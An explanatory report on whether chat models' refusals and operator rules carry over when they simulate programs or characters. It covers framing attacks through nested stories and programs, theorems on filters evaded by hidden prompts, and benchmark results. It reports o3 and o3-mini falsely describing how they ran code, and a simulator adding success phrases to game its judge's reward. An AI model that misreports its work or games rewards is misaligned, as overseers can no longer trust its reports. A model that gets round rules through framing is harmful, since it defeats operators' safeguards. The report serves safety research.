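# Whether a language model's safety behaviour carries over into the programs and characters it simulates

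## What it means for a language model to run a program or play a character

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write out what a program would print without running it. Jonas Degrave gave a well-known early demonstration in December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He told the chatbot to act as a Linux terminal, a text window in which a user types commands and the machine prints the results. ChatGPT listed folders, created a file and later showed its contents, and correctly answered a short program for the first ten prime numbers. Willison (2022), in *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT*, found the results "surprisingly realistic". There was no Linux machine, and the folders and files existed only as text in the conversation. A user who repeated the exercise that week got many correct answers and some wrong ones, such as a file size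 that was off by one byte.

Developers also train chat models to decline some requests, and the businesses that deploy the models add rules of their own. A model that declines a request in conversation might still answer the same request when it is framed as a program to run or a scene to write. Developers need to know how often this happens to decide where to put safeguards.

### How predicted text becomes a program's output

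La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, define a language model as a function

ψ: V* → P(V)

Here V is a vocabulary of tokens (words and pieces of words), V* is the set of all sequences of tokens, and P(V) is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary. Given the text so far, the function assigns a probability to each possible next token. To produce a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

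Developers first train the model on a very large body of books, articles, code and forum conversations, adjusting its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. Researchers call this stage pre-training and the resulting model a base model. To predict text well, the model has to learn more than common phrases. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue the solution correctly, a model must have learned how multi-digit multiplication works. A document that shows the one-line Python program `print(7 * 13)` and then its output poses the same kind of problem, since the most likely text after the program is 91.

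La Malfa and colleagues count a simulation as correct when the model's output matches the result of running the same program in a Python interpreter. A model can meet this standard by working through the operations or by recognising a familiar problem and recalling the result. They found signs of both in GPT-4 and other models of its time.

### Simulated and real execution

In simulated execution, the model writes or works out what a program would do, with no computer running the program. Sometimes the work is in plain view. Asked to trace a longer version of the multiplication, a model might write:

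```
a = 7          a is 7
b = 13         a is 7, b is 13
c = a * b      a is 7, b is 13, c is 91
print(c)       prints 91
```

*Debugging code world models* (2026) treats such a trace as a sequence of actions and states, where an action is a statement in the program and a state records the variables after that statement runs. Writing out the trace helps the model as well as the reader. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, models use their own earlier text as external memory, and each additional token gives them another pass through all the layers of the network. This fits La Malfa and colleagues' observation that, on simple programs, models made most of their mistakes when they wrote only the final result.

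Some developers train models specifically for this work. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team released Code World Model (*CWM*, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on records of real Python runs. Those records covered more than 120 million functions, according to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026). A "world model" here is a language model trained to predict what an environment, such as a terminal or an interpreter, would return.

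The simulation can also happen out of the user's sight. Reasoning models write a long working text, the chain of thought, before they reply, and a chat product may show the user only a summary of it. Some computation is never written as text and happens only in the numbers the network computes between reading the question and writing the answer. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks while preventing them from writing any reasoning before their answers. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, was right about half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer at that rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019. A one-line multiplication is far below this limit, so a model can simulate it without leaving any working for anyone to inspect.

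In real execution, a program or tool call runs on an actual machine and can change something. Anthropic's documentation page *Code execution tool* describes one such service. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes a command, the company's servers run it in a sandboxed Linux container without internet access, and the output returns to the model in a separate, labelled block. Any files the command creates are real, and the customer can download them. Claude chooses when to call the tool and answers simple arithmetic without it, so a question about `print(7 * 13)` may get a simulated answer even when a real interpreter is available.

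The two kinds of execution differ in reliability and in the harm a lapse can do. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for AI agents, contrasts a language model that predicts the next state with generated code that computes it. The code gives the same result each time, and others can replay and verify it. A simulated command to delete a folder deletes nothing, but simulated output can still give the user information they should not have.

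A model's own description of how it ran a program is poor evidence of what it actually did. Marks and colleagues cite a finding that o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Halstead and Westover gave the related model o3-mini a program that finds the factors of 6,340,427 and told it to carry out every step exactly as written. The model often said it had skipped nothing, but it consistently failed to find the factors, 1,861 and 3,407. Halstead and Westover suggest that training encouraged these false accounts, because the automated grader was given the reply without the hidden reasoning and could not always detect them. A log of tool calls shows whether a model used a tool to run the code.

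### Characters, frames and nesting

A model speaks as a character in the same way, because continuing a story requires it to predict what each person in the story would plausibly say. A persona is any character a model can speak as, and the default one in a chat product is the Assistant. The software lays out the conversation as a script with alternating turns for a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues argue that the Assistant is itself one simulated character among many.

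A simple program with fixed inputs has one correct output, whereas a character can plausibly say many things. This difference affects any test of safety behaviour. A model playing a fictional teacher can keep an answer secret and the story remains believable, but a model simulating a Python interpreter makes an error if it omits the result of a multiplication that the code prints.

The frame of a request is whatever the request is wrapped in, such as a program, an emulated machine, a story or a character. Nesting means putting one frame inside another. Degrave's demonstration ended with several nested frames. The emulated terminal connected to an imagined website, where an imagined chatbot answered questions, and Degrave then had the chatbot emulate another Linux machine. One model produced all of these frames as a single stream of text.

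### How models learn to refuse

A refusal occurs when a model declines a request that its developer trained it not to fulfil. This training happens in post-training, the stage after pre-training, when the developer scores the model's replies to conversations and adjusts its parameters to make better-scoring replies more probable. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes this as promoting replies in which the Assistant is knowledgeable and helpful and suppressing those in which it is ineffective or harmful. A refusal is therefore a learned tendency to continue some conversations in a particular way, and no separate software checks the request unless someone adds it.

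How reliably a model refuses a harmful request framed as a story or a program could depend on what its developer scores in training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, write that OpenAI traditionally trained its models to comply or refuse according to the user's intent, and that this can be brittle when a prompt obscures the intent. A story or a program can obscure it. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates the difficulty with a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from a student or from someone building explosives. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to training that focuses on whether the output is safe. In principle, this training should depend less on how the request is framed, because a dangerous instruction is equally usable whether the Assistant or a character states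 it. Experiments are needed to show how far that holds in practice.

Refusals are one part of a model's policies, which are the rules that its developer or the business deploying it sets for its output or actions. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". In the Spec, OpenAI ranks its own instructions first, then those of the businesses and programmers who build on its models, then those of users, an order it calls the chain of command. A business typically gives the model its rule as a written instruction at the start of the conversation. The model has not been trained specifically on that rule, so it can break the rule in cases where a trained refusal would hold.

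### Activations and the refusal direction

Researchers also study refusal by measuring a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. At each layer, the model computes one list of numbers per token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each list has 4,096 entries, so it is a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For a given layer and token position they averaged the activations within each group and subtracted one average from the other:

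r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The result is an arrow that points from the average harmless request towards the average harmful one. The researchers calculated an arrow for every layer and for each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. The refusal direction is the one that best controlled refusals while changing little else. They found one in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. When they added it to the activations of Google's Gemma 7B during a question about the physical benefits of yoga, the model declined to answer and called yoga potentially harmful. This shows that the direction can cause refusals, rather than only correlating with harmful requests.

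Later work found more than one direction related to refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, some of them harmful and others too vague to answer or beyond the model's abilities. The typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. *Minionese* (2026) describes research that separates the representation of harmfulness from that of refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction that seems to correspond to the default persona. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) compared that direction with the refusal direction in two small models and found cosines of −0.12 and −0.06, close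 to a right angle. Refusal and the Assistant persona therefore have distinct directions in these models, though distinct directions can still influence each other.

### A quiz assistant that must not say 91

Suppose a company runs a quiz, and one question is "What is 7 times 13?" The company instructs its quiz assistant never to state the answer, 91. A contestant can try to get the answer from the assistant in several ways that differ only in how the request is framed.

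| Request | Reply that keeps the policy | Reply that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the answer?" | The assistant declines | "91" |
| "What does `print(7 * 13)` print?" | The assistant declines to give the output | "91" |
| "Write a scene in which a teacher reads out the answer." | The bell rings before the teacher reaches it | The teacher reads out "91" |
| "Write a story in which a character runs the program." (nested) | The story leaves out what the screen shows | The character sees "91" on the screen |

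Carry-over means that safety behaviour seen in direct chat also appears when someone asks for the same content through a simulated program or character. If the assistant declines the direct question and also keeps the number out of its replies as a program or character, the company has some reason to trust its ordinary chat tests. For a rule with stakes this low, the written instruction may be enough protection.

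If the policy doesn't carry over, the assistant declines the direct question but gives the number when simulating a program or character. This spoils the quiz just as a direct answer would, and it means the company's chat tests overstated its protection. The company may then need to check all outgoing text, whether or not the assistant is simulating something. If the assistant has a code tool, a real interpreter will print 91 regardless of the instruction. The contestant will then see the number if the assistant includes it in its reply or if the company's app displays the tool's output.

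Spillover is unwanted safety behaviour that appears in a simulation and makes it less faithful. For example, the company's engineers might use the same assistant, with the same instruction, to predict what their scoring program will print. If one team's correct total is 91, the assistant might decline to give it, or it might write 90. The wrong number is more harmful than a refusal because it looks like an ordinary result, and the engineers may look for a fault in a program that works. Anyone who uses a model in place of a real terminal, for instance to train or test other AI systems, runs the same risk.

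The same reply can count as carry-over in one setting and spillover in another. Withholding a program's output protects the quiz but is a defect in the engineers' tool, so test designers have to decide beforehand where the policy should apply.

The quiz rule is also an instruction from a business, and revealing the number 91 harms nobody. A model that reveals it inside a story could still refuse a dangerous request inside the same story, because post-training taught that refusal directly. There is also little reason to expect a direction calculated from harmful and harmless prompts to respond to a quiz answer. Evidence about trained refusals should therefore be weighed separately from evidence about business rules, even when the frames are identical.

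## What mathematical proofs say about filtering a model that can compute

A business that does not trust a model to follow a rule can add a filter, a separate program that accepts or rejects prompts or outputs. Computer scientists have proved several theorems about what filters cannot do, based on a language model's ability to compute. If a prompt can contain any program, predicting what the model will write can be as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do, which no method can do correctly in every case.

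### A prompted model as a general-purpose computer

The usual standard for computing power is the Turing machine, an abstract device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of memory cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to write and which way to move. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a mechanical procedure can. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. Any system that can imitate every Turing machine is computationally universal, or Turing-complete.

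*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) proves that Google's existing chat model Gemini 1.5 Pro can, when run in a particular way, carry out any computation a Turing machine can. A language model can only take in a limited length of text at once, called its context window, whereas a Turing machine's tape can grow without limit. The proof therefore uses "extended" decoding, in which the model reads a small window at the front of a long string, software appends the model's reply to the end of the string, and the window moves along by one symbol. The string works like a queue, so everything in it eventually reaches the front.

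This procedure matches a Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system is a list of rules of the form

x₁…x_N → y

At each step, a Lag system finds the rule whose left side matches the first N symbols of the string, appends the rule's right side to the end and deletes the first symbol. The rule `ab → x`, for example, turns `abcd` into `bcdx`. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that Lag systems that read two symbols and write one or two can imitate any Turing machine. They then converted a small universal Turing machine, with 15 states and two tape symbols, into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols.

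Finally, the researchers checked that Gemini could apply the rules. They wrote one system prompt containing the whole rule list, set the model to always choose its most probable token, and tested it on each rule. It gave the right output in all 2,027 cases. Each step of the computation depends only on the two symbols at the front of the string, so these cases cover every step of every possible run. A finite test was therefore enough for a claim about all programs, provided the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

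Sixteen of the 2,027 rules write two symbols, and the rest write one. The string could never grow without those 16, and Schuurmans and colleagues proved that decoding one symbol at a time is not computationally universal. The procedure is also extremely slow. Their formula gives n(n − 1)² + 3n calls to the model to imitate one rightward move of the Turing machine's head on a string of n symbols, or 980,400 calls when n is 100. In each call the model only looks up a rule in its prompt, while outside software stores the string. The proof therefore covers only what a model can compute in principle, and experiments are needed to measure how accurately models trace ordinary programs.

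### Universality without training

Google later retired the Gemini model, so outsiders could no longer repeat the check. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) repeats it on a version of Llama 4, whose weights Meta has published, using a smaller Lag system with 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. An automated search found a system prompt that made the model apply every rule correctly.

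They also tested untrained networks with random parameters. Such a network cannot follow written instructions, so the researchers trained two helper networks, one to translate each symbol into an input for the random network and one to translate its output back. They left the random network unchanged. Across 30 random initialisations and three network designs, every run above a modest size got all 1,857 rules right. The helpers handle one symbol at a time, so the random network must have combined the two symbols in each rule. The results support, but do not prove, a 2024 conjecture by Schuurmans and colleagues that almost every randomly initialised language model is universal.

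Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training does not add computing power but does add "programmability", which is how easily one can find a prompt that produces a desired computation. Refusal training does not seem to remove computing power either, since the Gemini and Llama models were both chat models and both applied every rule. But the symbols had no harmful meaning, so neither model had anything to refuse.

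Universality also doesn't give a user access to the model's knowledge. A simulated Lag system outputs only what its rules and input determine, so someone who writes a program to print a dangerous recipe must already have the recipe or a way to compute it. The safety concern arises when a model combines computation with knowledge from its training, which the universality proofs do not cover.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved a different kind of result. A Transformer is the network design behind most language models. They showed that there is a single Transformer Γ such that, for every computable function φ, there is a prompt π that makes Γ compute φ(x) for every input x. In symbols, leaving out the steps that encode the input and extract the answer:

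∃Γ ∀φ ∃π ∀x: Γ(π · x) = φ(x)

The researchers specified Γ for the proof rather than training it. They also assumed exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention, the operation by which a Transformer combines information from different tokens. The theorem therefore shows what the Transformer design allows, whereas Schuurmans and colleagues tested a commercial product.

Γ is far more efficient than the Lag system. A calculation that takes a Turing machine t steps takes Γ on the order of t log t written steps. These steps are essential because a Transformer that answers immediately cannot even determine whether the number of ones is odd for strings of every length.

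### Rice's theorem and a program that may print 91

Suppose the quiz company from the earlier example lets contestants submit programs for its assistant to simulate. It adds a filter that reads each program and rejects those that would print 91, the answer to 7 times 13. The program `print(7 * 13)` is easy to reject. The following program is harder:

```
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
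print(7 * 13)
```

The program tests the even numbers in turn, starting from 4. If it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, it prints 91 and stops. Otherwise it runs forever. Deciding whether it prints 91 therefore amounts to deciding Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

A cleverer filter might handle this program, but no filter can correctly determine for every program whether it will print 91. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints the product of 7 and 13. The new program prints 91 if and only if P finishes, so we could use the filter to determine whether P ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

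Rice's theorem extends this conclusion to almost every property of what programs do. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, state it as follows:

For any nontrivial set ℙ of languages, {⟨M⟩ : L(M) ∈ ℙ} is undecidable.

Here ⟨M⟩ is the written description of a Turing machine M, and L(M) is its language, the set of inputs it accepts. A set of languages is nontrivial if it contains the languages of some Turing machines but not others. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the correct yes-or-no answer in every case.

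The theorem rules out only a filter that makes no mistakes in either direction, so useful filters are still possible. A filter can be right about most of the programs that people submit. It can also reject every program it cannot verify, for example by running each one for a second and rejecting those that have not finished. That filter would never accept a 91, but it would reject some harmless programs.

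The difficulty also comes from judging a program before anyone runs it. Once the assistant has written its reply, a simple text search can check whether the reply contains "91".

### Rules about meaning

Glukhov and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that providers cannot reliably enforce semantic rules, which concern what a text means. They contrasted these with syntactic rules, which concern only a text's form. For example, if the answer to a question is 91, a text search can enforce the syntactic rule "The reply must not contain the characters 91", but a reply of "ninety-one" would satisfy that rule and still reveal the answer. The semantic rule "The reply must not reveal the answer" forbids both replies.

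Language models read and write programs, so a rule about meaning has to cover programs too. Glukhov and colleagues take the meaning of a program to be its behaviour. If a provider permits some behaviours and forbids others, Rice's theorem implies that no filter can correctly sort all programs into permitted and forbidden ones, whether they appear in prompts or in outputs.

Glukhov and colleagues note that the undecidability result "does not technically apply" to real systems, because computers have limited memory and prompts and replies have limited lengths. A filter could in principle follow a program on a finite machine until the program stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would show that it runs forever. This is generally impractical because even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states. Glukhov and colleagues point to malware detection as a field where judging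 programs has remained hard in practice.

Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can encode its output in any reversible way a user requests, and that the filter does not know how the user will decode it. Any permitted text might then stand for a forbidden one, so a consistent semantic filter must permit everything or nothing. These assumptions are demanding, and the researchers acknowledge that models make mistakes when following such instructions. The theorem also sets a very strict standard of success. A quiz filter would have to block a reply of "42" because some contestant might have a private code in which it means 91. The company can accept that risk and still benefit from blocking plain answers.

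Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring. They also note that a provider could restrict replies to an approved list, which would give stronger protection but make the model much less useful.

### Filters that are faster than the model

With finite computers, the practical question is how much computing time a filter needs. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some models, no filter much faster than the model itself can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

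The formal theorem has several parts. Let λ be a security parameter, a number that sets the size of the cryptographic problem. Let t be a time parameter, which can range from a polynomial in λ to an exponential in λ. There is a constant ε between 0 and 1 such that the following holds for all λ and t in that range. Take

- any language model M that needs at most on the order of t steps per token,
- any set S of harmful prompts, within certain limits on its size, and
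- any fast generator G of innocent prompts, provided that its prompts are varied enough.

Then there exist another model M′, which needs at most on the order of t steps per token multiplied by a polynomial in λ, and a fast generator G′ of harmful prompts, such that

1. for every m in S, the replies of M′ to prompts from G′(m) have almost the same distribution as the replies of M to m;
2. M′ and M behave identically on a prompt from G, with probability at least 1 − λ^(−Ω(1)); and
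3. for every m in S and every filter F that runs in time o(t^ε), F's advantage in distinguishing prompts from G′(m) from prompts from G is at most λ^(−Ω(1)).

λ^(−Ω(1)) stands for a quantity that shrinks towards zero as λ grows, and o(t^ε) for one that grows more slowly than t^ε. Condition 1 means that the hidden prompts work. Condition 2 means that M′ looks normal to almost all innocent users. Condition 3 means that a fast filter that accepts 99% of innocent prompts will also accept about 99% of the hidden harmful ones.

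For any model M, the theorem supplies a different model, M′, on which the hidden prompts work. It therefore does not show that such prompts exist for GPT-5 or any other particular product. But the theorem fixes M′ before the filter, so the same M′ defeats every sufficiently fast filter, including filters that people design after studying how M′ responds.

The theorem assumes that a certain kind of time-lock puzzle is secure. These puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996, are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, and adding more machines does not speed this up. Ball and colleagues note that nobody has proved this property, although decades of experience support it. The puzzle in their proof relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, as RSA encryption does. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains that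 a quantum computer could break RSA efficiently. This version of the theorem might therefore not apply to a filter running on one. Cryptographers have built other time-lock puzzles that may withstand quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to those puzzles.

They proved three related theorems as well, which make different assumptions and cover different filters.

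| Where the filter acts | Assumption | Filters that fail | What the proof may choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| On prompts | Secure time-lock puzzles | Those much faster than the model | The model |
| On prompts | One-way functions exist | All that run in polynomial time | A model that shares a secret key with the malicious user |
| On prompts | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time | A model with a published key |
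| On outputs | Secure time-lock puzzles | All efficient ones, even those slower than the model | The model and the measure of harm |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Polynomial time is the usual theoretical standard for a practical algorithm, so the two theorems about keys cover much stronger filters than the main theorem does, but they apply only when the model cooperates with the attacker.

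The output theorem covers cases in which harm is hard to recognise, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. This also limits what the theorem about prompts implies in practice, because if a harmful prompt gets past the first filter, a second filter can still block a plainly harmful reply. For example, a quiz company can search replies for the answer without needing to understand the prompts.

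### How far the theorems reach

All these results concern worst cases. Ball and colleagues prove that some models defeat fast filters, and they call the behaviour of their own model contrived. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the theorem by describing the work as applying to any filter-based system and any future technology.

They defend the relevance of the result by pointing out that weaknesses which look artificial in theory have led to real attacks. In 2016, an attacker used a seemingly contrived flaw in Ethereum smart contracts to steal more than $60 million. There is also some practical evidence that filters are vulnerable. According to Quanta Magazine, a team led by Jaiden Fairoze used the gap in computing power between filter and model to get forbidden information from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

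*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the work, also considers an outside body that imposes a filter on models it cannot inspect. Such a body needs a filter that works for every model a developer might submit, so a single counterexample rules out a guarantee. This argument is sound for a regulator that does not trust the developer, but it has less force for a company that filters a model it trained and can examine.

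*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the output theorem in a general framework for security proofs. The restatement shows that the proof changes the measure of harm along with the model, so outputs that were benign under the old measure become harmful under the new one. A developer with a fixed, checkable definition of harm is therefore in a better position than one might conclude from the theorem.

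*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) presents theorems about filters that can make only a limited number of queries, and extends the argument to role-play. It compares harmful details inside a story to the hidden prompts of Ball and colleagues, because the details are mixed with legitimate creative writing. The comparison is only an analogy, because cryptography makes the hidden prompts unreadable to a fast filter, whereas any filter that understands English can read a story in plain English. A keyword filter may well miss the harmful details, but the cryptographic proof is no reason to expect that a capable language model would.

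The main theorem is also limited to filters that run in less than about t^ε steps, where t is the number of steps the model takes. If ε were one half and the model took a million steps, for instance, the theorem would apply only to filters that take fewer than about a thousand. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety needs resources comparable to those for capability, but their proof leaves open whether a filter that takes between t^ε and t steps could succeed.

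They doubt that strong filters are a good solution, because someone would have to make the filter itself safe, and a safe filter as capable as the model could replace it. They raise this objection against Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 that an AI without goals of its own could act as a guardrail for more agentic systems. A filter as large as the model could also roughly double the computation for each reply, though a business may be willing to pay for this in its most sensitive uses.

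Relying on the model's own refusals is another way to avoid the gap in computing power between a filter and the model. If a model has to work out what a prompt means before it can answer, it can in principle refuse once it has done so. Ball and colleagues argue for this kind of design when they write that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment. Their theorems do not show whether today's refusal training achieves it, so experiments are still needed to find out whether safety behaviour carries over into simulated programs and characters.

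The filters in these theorems also have no access to the model's weights or activations. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations, can be much faster than the model because it uses the results of the model's own computation. The theorems neither rule out a reliable probe nor show that one exists. Ball and colleagues recommend giving government auditors access to models' internals, including weights.

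An operator can also help the filter by capping the model's computation on each request or giving the filter more, because the hidden prompts work only if the model can spend far more time on them than the filter can. The universality proofs also require a string that can grow without limit, which no deployed product provides.

Rules about actions avoid much of the difficulty when a program really runs. Code in a container with no internet connection cannot contact an outside server, whatever it was meant to do. Rice's theorem is no obstacle because nobody has to predict the program's behaviour; the container blocks the action when the program attempts it. This protection does not extend to simulated execution, in which the model produces only text.

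## How accurately models simulate programs and computers

Language models make mistakes when they simulate programs, which makes it harder to test whether safety behaviour carries over. If the quiz assistant writes 90 when simulating a program that should print 91, it may have changed the answer because of the company's rule, or it may have miscalculated. To tell which, a tester needs to know how often the model correctly predicts the output of similar programs when no rule forbids that output.

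### Final outputs and intermediate values

Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built 400 test cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming-contest problems. The language models received each program and its input, but no tools for running it. The researchers asked for the final output on two inputs, one leading to a short run and the other to a longer one. They also asked for the values of certain variables partway through a loop in the longer run and just after that loop ended. They ran the programs themselves to get the correct answers.

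One of these programs reads a string of zeros and ones and updates two counts and a running total for each character. Given 00110, it prints 9. The longer input is "01" repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times. The running total is 63,250 halfway through, and the program prints 251,502 at the end.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers among the responses that each model completed.

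| Model | Reasoning | Output, short run | Output, longer run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | High | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | High | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | Off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
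| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Reasoning made the largest difference to accuracy. Across all four kinds of question, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 74.8% of the time with high reasoning and 25.2% with minimal reasoning. Models therefore seem to do most of their longer simulations in the chain of thought, which the developer can inspect.

The longer runs were also harder. In 2,397 comparisons of the same Python program on two inputs, models were right only on the shorter run in 528 cases and only on the longer run in 147. Length may not be the only cause, because a different input also changes the numbers involved and the path through the program. The hardest program was a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The best model answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and the others got none right.

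A model can produce the correct output without tracing every step. In the example with 1,002 repetitions, every second character adds 2 to the total, and the characters in between add 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000. A model that notices this can calculate 501 × 2 + 250,500 = 251,502 without following the loop. Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy scores cannot distinguish such shortcuts from step-by-step simulation. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models and found that they sometimes reached the right output with wrong intermediate values. Accuracy also varied considerably between programs that do the same thing but are written differently. A test of whether safety behaviour carries over may therefore give an unrepresentative result if it uses only one program.

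Models have improved a great deal since 2024, when La Malfa and colleagues found that the best models became much less accurate once loops were nested more than two deep. When asked to simulate a sorting program on a long list, GPT-3.5 Turbo often skipped the procedure and just wrote out the sorted list, which the researchers called "lazy execution".

### Why some benchmark scores are so low

Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026), in *CodeAlchemy*, report a far lower score on their benchmark TraceEval, which has 1,050 programs in 14 languages. Each program prints a record of its progress as it runs, such as the value of a variable or the branch it takes, and the model has to predict the whole record. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, predicted it exactly in 5.6% of cases.

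The researchers chose hard programs. They started with about 94,000 candidates and removed those with unpredictable output, such as programs that depend on the time of day. They then tested smaller models on the rest and, for each language, kept the 75 programs on which those models did worst, leaving out programs that all the models failed almost completely. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well Claude would do on typical code.

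Requiring an exact match lowers the score further. If a model has a probability p of getting each line right, and errors on different lines are independent, it reproduces a record of n lines perfectly with probability

pⁿ

If errors were independent, a model that gets 99% of lines right would reproduce a 100-line record about 37% of the time and a 300-line record, the longest that TraceEval allows, about 5% of the time. In real programs errors are not independent, because one wrong value can spoil every later line that uses it. Claude scored 30.8% on a measure that gives credit for partial overlap with the correct record. Its exact-match score therefore greatly understates how much it got right, but it still missed most of the record.

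The right measure of accuracy depends on what the simulation is for. For the quiz company, a single correct line containing 91 reveals the answer, even if the rest of the output is wrong. An engineer testing software in a simulated terminal may need every line to be right.

### Training a model to simulate execution

Developers can train this skill directly because running programs gives them as many correct answers as they need. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) did so in two stages in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*.

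Researchers recorded the line-by-line execution of about 30 million Python functions. A language model rewrote the records as explanations in ordinary English, and the researchers discarded any explanation that gave the wrong output. They then trained other models on the remaining explanations and tested the effect on CRUXEval, a benchmark of 800 Python functions between 3 and 13 lines long. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an undergraduate-level programmer should be able to solve these problems mentally. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 75.5% when its training included the explanations and 48.5% when it did not.

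The other stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The model predicted the output of contest programs and received +1 for a correct prediction and −1 otherwise. After reinforcement learning on both this task and solving contest problems, Meta's Code World Model correctly predicted the output of its own programs 80.2% of the time on one set of problems, compared with 57.7% for the version Meta released.

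The simulations were good enough to help with programming. Maimon and colleagues had a model write a solution, simulate it on example inputs and revise it if the simulated output was wrong. The model solved 63.2% of one set of contest problems this way, compared with 65.3% when given the results of real execution. The models still had trouble with heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers, and the researchers tested only single-file programs.

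Under this scoring, a refusal would earn −1, the same as a wrong answer, so this training favours completing every simulation. That is harmless for contest programs, but a developer who used it on programs with dangerous outputs would be training the model not to refuse.

### Models trained to act as the environment

Some developers train a model to stand in for a whole computer or website, usually so that they can train or test AI agents without setting up the real system. Meta's Code World Model was an early example. According to *CWM*, the model's training data included records of Python runs and sessions in which agents worked inside Docker containers, which are isolated Linux environments. Chen and colleagues report that in an 8-billion-parameter version, adding the Python records raised the CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%. The score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs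 in real software, stayed at about 18.5%, so a model can get better at simulating code without getting better at practical programming.

Alibaba's Qwen Team extended the approach to seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web browsers, Android phones and search engines. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, and more than 10 million recorded interactions between agents and environments. The team first trained the models to predict what the environments returned, and then to reason about each prediction before making it. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with most of the reward coming from another language model acting as a judge. At this stage the simulator learned to add phrases about how successful an operation had been, because these raised its score. The team countered this partly by checking some predictions with ordinary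 code.

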